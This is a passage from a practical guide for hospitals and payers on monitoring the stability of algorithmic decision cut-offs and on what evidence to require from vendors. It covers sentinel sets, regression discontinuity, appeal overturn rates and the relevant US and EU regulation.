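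Before relying on a band, a hospital or payer can have two reviewers separately decide 200 borderline cases without seeing the software's answer. If they disagree on 60, sending such cases to one reviewer will not make the decisions more consistent. It may still make them more accurate if the reviewers use information the software lacks. Otherwise the money would be better spent on a second measurement or clearer criteria for the reviewers.

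## Monitoring in use, and the evidence to ask for

A hospital or payer can choose a sensible review band and find a year later that it no longer works. The vendor may have retrained the model, a laboratory may have changed its method, or doctors' offices may have learned what the software looks for. Monitoring repeats a few of the earlier measurements on a schedule and compares the results with those from the launch. A workable routine has five parts:

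1. Every week, count the cases near each cut-off and the blanks in each input.
2. Every quarter, compare predicted with observed frequencies near the cut-off.
3. After every change to the system, and before it goes live, rerun the sentinel set and a month of recent cases.
4. Once a year, compare outcomes by score band, especially just above and just below the cut-off.
5. Throughout the year, record appeals and staff overrides, and check a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested.

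### Counting cases near the cut-off

The weekly count gives the earliest warning because it doesn't need outcomes. The insurer with 10,000 requests a month normally has about 800 scoring within 0.02 of its cut-off, and that number varies by chance between about 750 and 850. If it rises to 1,200, the density f has gone from 2 to 3. With the same score noise, about 720 decisions a month then differ from what they would be without noise, up from 480, even though the model hasn't changed.

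The cause could be a new clinic with more borderline patients, a service that the payer has just added to its list, or a fault in the data. Counting missing values helps to tell these apart. In the earlier example, 2% of requests lacked a CA125 result, and this flipped 0.3% of all decisions. If a broken link to a laboratory raises the share of requests without a result to 10%, missing results flip 1.5% of decisions.

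The count can also stay the same while decisions change. If scores are spread evenly around the cut-off and all of them rise by 0.01, as many enter the zone from below as leave it at the top. The insurer still counts 800 cases in the zone, but 2% of its decisions have changed. Plotting the average score alongside the count would show this drift.

### Calibration near the cut-off

A model can predict the total number of cases correctly and still be badly calibrated near the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 women score about 0.10 and another 1,000 score about 0.50, so the model predicts 600 cancers. If the real risks are 0.16 and 0.44, there will be 160 + 440 = 600 cancers, as predicted, but women at the clinic's cut-off of 0.10 will have a real risk of 0.16.

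The check therefore has to use a narrow band, and narrow bands contain few patients. Among 400 women who score between 0.08 and 0.12, about 40 should have cancer, and chance would usually keep the number between 28 and 52. If their real risk were 0.16, about 64 would have cancer, well above that range. With only 100 women, the expected number is 10 and the usual range is 4 to 16, so the clinic would miss the same error about half the time. A small clinic may need to pool data from several quarters.

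Outcome data are often incomplete because the decision determines whose outcome is recorded. A pathologist examines the tumours of women who have surgery, but the clinic learns about a cancer in a woman it did not refer only if someone follows her up. An insurer doesn't find out whether a reviewer would have refused a request that the software approved unless a reviewer checks it. The insurer can send 200 randomly chosen automatic approvals to a reviewer every quarter, after the patients have received them, so that the check delays nobody's care.

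Successful treatment can also make a good model look wrong. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient's organs never fail, the hospital may record the alert as a false alarm. A vendor that retrains on those records will train the model to give such patients lower scores, and similar patients may later get no alert.

### What 300 sentinel cases can detect

A sentinel set is a fixed set of cases that the tester reruns after every change to the system. If an update flips the decision in 1% of comparable cases, a set of 300 has about a 95% chance of showing at least one flip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the update flips only one case in 1,000, that chance falls to 26%, and the tester would need about 3,000 cases to raise it to 95%.

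That calculation applies only to requests comparable to the test cases. If all 300 cases lie within 0.02 of the insurer's cut-off, a flip rate of 1% among them could mean as few as eight changed decisions in 10,000 requests, because only 8% of requests are that close. Cases near the cut-off make the set sensitive to small changes in scores, but the set also needs some cases far from it, where any flip is a reason to investigate. With 200 near cases and 100 far ones, the far group can reliably detect only faults that flip at least 3% of such cases.

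One flip in 300 cases is weak evidence of how common flips are, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%. The hospital should decide before the update how many flips it will accept. If it tolerates a rate of 1%, it could hold back any update that causes seven or more flips. At that rate it should expect about three, and seven or more would happen by chance in only about 3% of updates. It should also store the scores, so that it can detect a general rise even if none of the 300 cases crosses the cut-off.

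Several practical details determine whether the results mean anything:

- The set should hold the original documents and measurements, so that each rerun tests the whole live system.
- Stored records get older. A patient who was 64 when the tester saved the record turns 65, and a diagnosis drops out of a 12-month search. The tester has to fix the system's date or move all the dates in the record forward together.
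- Clinicians should record the right decision for each case in advance. If a guideline has changed, some flips will be corrections.
- The vendor should not see the cases, or it may tune the model to them. Replacing a fifth of the set each year keeps it current and leaves enough old cases for comparison.
- A language model needs several runs per case, compared with several runs of the old version. If another company hosts the model, the tester should also rerun the set weekly, because the host may change something without announcing it.

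A sentinel set tests the system on past patients, so the weekly count is still needed to detect changes in current requests, such as requests coming from a new clinic with different habits.

### An approval rate that stays at 60%

Vendors often report that an update left the approval rate unchanged. Suppose the insurer ran both versions on the same 10,000 requests and got this result:

| | New version approves | New version sends to review | Total |
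|---|---|---|---|
| Old version approved | 5,500 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Old version sent to review | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Both versions of the classifier approve 60% of requests immediately. But out of 10,000 requests, the update moved 500 (5%) from immediate approval to review and another 500 from review to immediate approval, so it changed the route for one request in ten. The monthly approval rate would not reveal these changes because it depends only on the totals.

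The insurer can obtain the full table by running the new version alongside the old one for a month without acting on the new version's decisions. It should then have clinicians read a sample from each group of 500 without knowing which version approved which request. If they judge the requests that gained approval to be clearly stronger than those that lost it, the update has probably improved the decisions. If they see no difference, the update has mostly replaced one set of approved borderline patients with another.

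### Outcomes on either side of the cut-off

The monitoring described so far shows whether decisions change. To learn whether a changed decision harms anyone, the hospital can compare outcomes for patients just above and just below the cut-off. Researchers used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study the South African rule on HIV drugs. It works because borderline patients fall on one side or the other largely by chance.

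The calculation must account for patients with higher scores being sicker. Suppose a hospital responds to scores of 65 or more, the risk of a crisis rises by one percentage point for every point of score, and the response lowers that risk by ten percentage points. The risk is 30% just below 65 and 20% just above it. If the hospital compares everyone from 58 to 65 with everyone from 65 to 72, the average risks are 26.5% and 23.5%, so the response seems to lower risk by only three percentage points. The hospital can recover the full ten-point reduction by fitting one line to the outcomes below the cut-off and another to those above it, then measuring the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

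Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated an alert for clinical deterioration at Stanford Hospital. The Epic Deterioration Index uses 31 measurements to score inpatients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. Between January 2021 and November 2022, 9,938 adults stayed in the four units that introduced the alert, and 963 of them had a highest score within seven points of 65.

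At the cut-off, the alert lowered the share of patients who needed an emergency response team, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for a stopped heart by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). If that estimate is right, about ten more of every 100 patients who lose their alert through a flip at 65 will need such care, although the confidence interval runs from about one to 20.

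Gallo and colleagues found no jump in age or other illnesses at a score of 65, which supports the assumption that the patients on either side were alike. They also looked at 1,731 patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to staff. Without an alert there should be no gap at 65, and the difference was a statistically insignificant 2.7 points in the opposite direction.

The result is still fragile. The confidence interval included zero when the analysis used a range wider than nine points on either side of the cut-off. Deaths hardly changed, though the interval for deaths ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. Bedside meetings may also have replaced some calls to the emergency team, so part of the reduction may reflect a different way of handling the same crises. The estimate applies only to patients near the cut-off of 65. Gallo and colleagues suggest moving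 the cut-off in steps and repeating the analysis to learn about other patients.

The method also needs many patients. Nearly two years of data from four units gave a margin of error of about ten points, and halving it would take roughly four times as many patients. A small hospital that finds no gap has therefore not shown that flips are harmless. The analysis also requires measuring the same outcome in both groups. An insurer could use hospital admissions within six months, which appear in its billing records whether or not it approved the request.

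### Scores that pile up on one side

Regression discontinuity fails if people can move patients across the cut-off. Suppose surgeons learn that the insurer approves operations for tumours of 60 mm and questions those of 58 mm. Some will record a 58 mm tumour as 60 mm, and the group just above the cut-off will then include patients who belong below it.

Such documentation makes the counts on either side of the cut-off uneven. Of 800 requests within 0.02 of the cut-off, about 400 should lie on each side if scores are spread evenly. Chance will seldom produce a split more uneven than 430 to 370, so a split of 500 to 300 needs another explanation. The number of cases may also rise or fall gradually along the scale, so the tester should look for a sudden step at the cut-off. The McCrary test is a statistical check for such a step. Gallo and colleagues used it and found no step at 65, as one would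 expect for a score that combines 31 measurements and changes every 15 minutes.

A screening programme in Malaysia also passed this check. Its field workers gave a referral card to adults with a body mass index above 25, and *Community-Based BMI Screening for Overweight and Obesity in Adults* found no pile-up among 6,561 measurements. The field workers had no obvious reason to alter a weight.

Payment rules can give providers a reason to move patients across a cut-off. In Dutch rehabilitation care, the payment category changes when a patient's hours of treatment pass certain thresholds. *Provider responses to discontinuous tariffs* found strong visual evidence of manipulation at certain providers, mainly around the first threshold. Because the thresholds are based on hours of treatment, these providers may have changed the care itself as well as the record.

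A pile-up at the cut-off shows that people respond to it, but not how. English hospitals were paid if enough of their staff had flu vaccinations, and their vaccination rates clustered around the required level. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* considers whether hospitals manipulated their figures or stopped trying once they reached the target. For a payer, the harmless explanation might be that a surgeon has learned which facts the payer wants and now includes true ones she used to leave out.

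To tell these apart, the payer can compare 50 requests just above the cut-off with the original scans and laboratory reports. It should also look for clusters of values in single inputs, since a doctor's office is more likely to know that 60 mm matters than to know the score. People also round measurements, so they will record many tumours as 60 mm even where no decision depends on that figure. Requests from before the payer introduced the criterion show how much of the clustering is ordinary rounding.

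The payer must also keep the refused requests. Norway tightened its criteria for subsidised orthodontic treatment in January 2020 because the health ministry believed some of the money was being spent on correcting very minor problems. Afterwards, according to *When Can Orthodontic Over-Treatment Be Measured*, the records again showed almost everyone qualifying, now under the stricter rule. If a file contains only people who met the criteria in force, nobody can tell from it whether those criteria are too loose or the paperwork has adapted to them.

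### Why a 67% overturn rate is not an error rate

Successful appeals are the most visible sign that an insurer's decisions could have gone the other way. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest figures for Medicare Advantage. In 2025, six large insurers with 69% of all Medicare Advantage members overturned an average of 67% of the standard denials that patients or their doctors appealed. Rates ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

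For 2024, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives 80.7%. The fall to 67% in 2025 doesn't show that insurers improved, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and counts partly successful appeals, while the 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and weights each insurer by its number of members.

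In the 2024 data, patients appealed 11.5% of denials, or 115 of every 1,000, and won about 93 of those appeals. Nobody re-examined the other 885 denials. The error rate would be 9% if only the overturned denials were mistakes, and 98% if all 885 were mistakes too. The overturn rate cannot narrow that range, because people who appeal probably differ from those who don't. They may have stronger cases, more persistent doctors or more serious illnesses.

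An overturned denial is not always a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. In that case the patient still had to wait, but the reviewer may have decided correctly on the information available.

The overturn rate also depends on the service. The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) studied 19 insurers' decisions on care after a hospital stay in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that patients appealed 18% of denials for skilled nursing facilities and won 95% of those appeals. They won only 43% of appeals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers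 Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing, 54% for rehabilitation and 65% for long-term care hospitals. An insurer's overall overturn rate could therefore rise just because more of its appeals concerned skilled nursing.

The rate was 97% for denials that naviHealth had issued. That is a reason to examine naviHealth's first reviews closely, but it is not evidence about nH Predict's forecasts, because these denials concern admission.

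Overturn rates also depend on the appeal system. In Medicare Advantage, a plan that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested this may make plans review the first appeal more carefully. Medicaid plans and insurers on the federal marketplace, where no such review is automatic, overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively.

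A sample of all denials gives a much better estimate of the error rate. According to Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization*, the inspector general reported in 2022 that more than one in ten such denials had apparently met the coverage rules. A payer can do the same by having independent clinicians review 200 random uncontested denials every year. If they would have approved 26 of them, the estimated error rate is 13%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

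Appeals are still useful for finding faults. The payer should record the model version, the score and the reason for each reversal. A reversal based on a new document suggests a fault in the request form or the document search. If a second reviewer approves the same record, the first decision depended on who or what read it. A cluster of such reversals in the month after an update would justify rerunning the sentinel set. In triage, where nobody appeals, nurses' overrides and unplanned returns within a few days can serve the same purpose.

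### What the law requires

US Medicare rules restrict how a Medicare Advantage plan may use a score. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) lets a plan use an algorithm to help with coverage decisions, but the plan must base each decision on the individual patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A tool that decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own information does not comply. A plan also cannot end nursing care based only on a model's prediction that the patient would be ready to leave; someone must reassess the patient first.

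The memo also bars plans from using artificial intelligence to shift their coverage criteria over time, since those criteria must be public and fixed. This seems to rule out a model that refuses more patients after retraining while the published criteria stay the same. The memo doesn't discuss cut-offs that only send requests to review, such as the one EviCore's former employees described, and it is less clear that the rule restricts them, because a reviewer then applies the published criteria.

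A separate regulation requires a clinician with sufficient expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's criteria, to review any full or partial denial on grounds of medical necessity before the plan issues it (PocketLaw, *Organization determinations*). The clinician must also hold a current, unrestricted licence (FindLaw, *Organization determinations*). The Biden administration had proposed further limits on AI, but CMS left them out of its final rule in April 2025, according to Patil and Graham in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. Enforcement has so far offered little guidance on brittleness. CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Virtix in the WISeR pilot because of missed 72-hour deadlines, not the accuracy of its software (Parker Poe, *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews*, 2026).

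Some states describe the reviewer's job in more detail. Arizona's HB 2175 requires clinical staff to review every prior-authorisation denial individually. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the bill's requirement that medical directors "exercise independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. On paper, that addresses automation bias. But like the federal rule, it applies to denials, so a payer can comply and still approve one of two identical requests immediately while sending the other to review.

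The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. This includes some triage and sepsis software, depending on its purpose, but generally not tools that only determine eligibility for benefits. The maker of a cleared device normally needs new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. However, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, the tests each must pass and their likely effects. The maker can then retrain the model within the plan without new clearance. A hospital should request this plan and check whether its tests compare decisions on the same patients or only average accuracy. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 also recommends that makers plan how to monitor performance after release, but such guidance is not binding.

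The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk both systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare services. Providers must make these systems appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. They must also allow human oversight and monitor the systems after sale. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they apply from 2 August 2028, so the buyer of a triage tool that is also a medical device should ask which date the maker is working towards.

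None of these rules explicitly requires a flip test. The EU's robustness duty comes closest, and a provider could reasonably use flip rates to show that it complies. Until a regulator asks for flip rates, the buyer has to require them in the contract.

### Evidence to request from a developer or vendor

An honest vendor may lack some of this evidence, especially for a new product. For most items, the buyer can reasonably accept a commitment to run the missing test on the buyer's own cases by a set date. Before signing, however, the buyer should insist on the list of cut-offs, a comparison of versions on the same cases, and advance notice of changes. Earlier sections explain how to run each test.

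| Evidence to request | An answer that should fail |
|---|---|
| Every cut-off, with its dates, the person who set it and the harms it balances | "The setting is proprietary", or a number without a reason |
| The share of local cases within 0.02 and 0.05 of each cut-off | An AUROC or an overall accuracy |
| Calibration near the cut-off, with the number of local patients in the band | A calibration plot from another hospital |
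| Decisions changed by at least 200 refits, with new samples and new seeds | "We fix the seed, so the model is reproducible" |
| The flip rate for each realistic change in measurements, codes and blanks, run through the live system | One average over all changes, or a test of the model alone |
| For language models, clinician-checked rewrites and repeat runs at the live settings | Identical answers to identical text at temperature zero |
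| Flip rates by patient group and in each direction | "The overall rate is below 5%" |
| The rules for rounding, ties and missing values | "That happens before the data reach our model" |
| Old and new versions compared on the same cases for the last three updates | "The approval rate did not change" |
| How often reviewers depart from the software, and how often two reviewers agree without seeing its answer | "A human makes the final decision" |
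| An independent check of random uncontested denials, or of low-urgency patients in triage | An appeal overturn rate, or "very few patients complain" |
| Outcomes just above and below the cut-off, with a check for pile-ups | A fall in average costs or deaths since the launch |
| Advance notice of every change, time to rerun the sentinel set and a way to restore the old version | "Updates are automatic, so you always have the latest model" |
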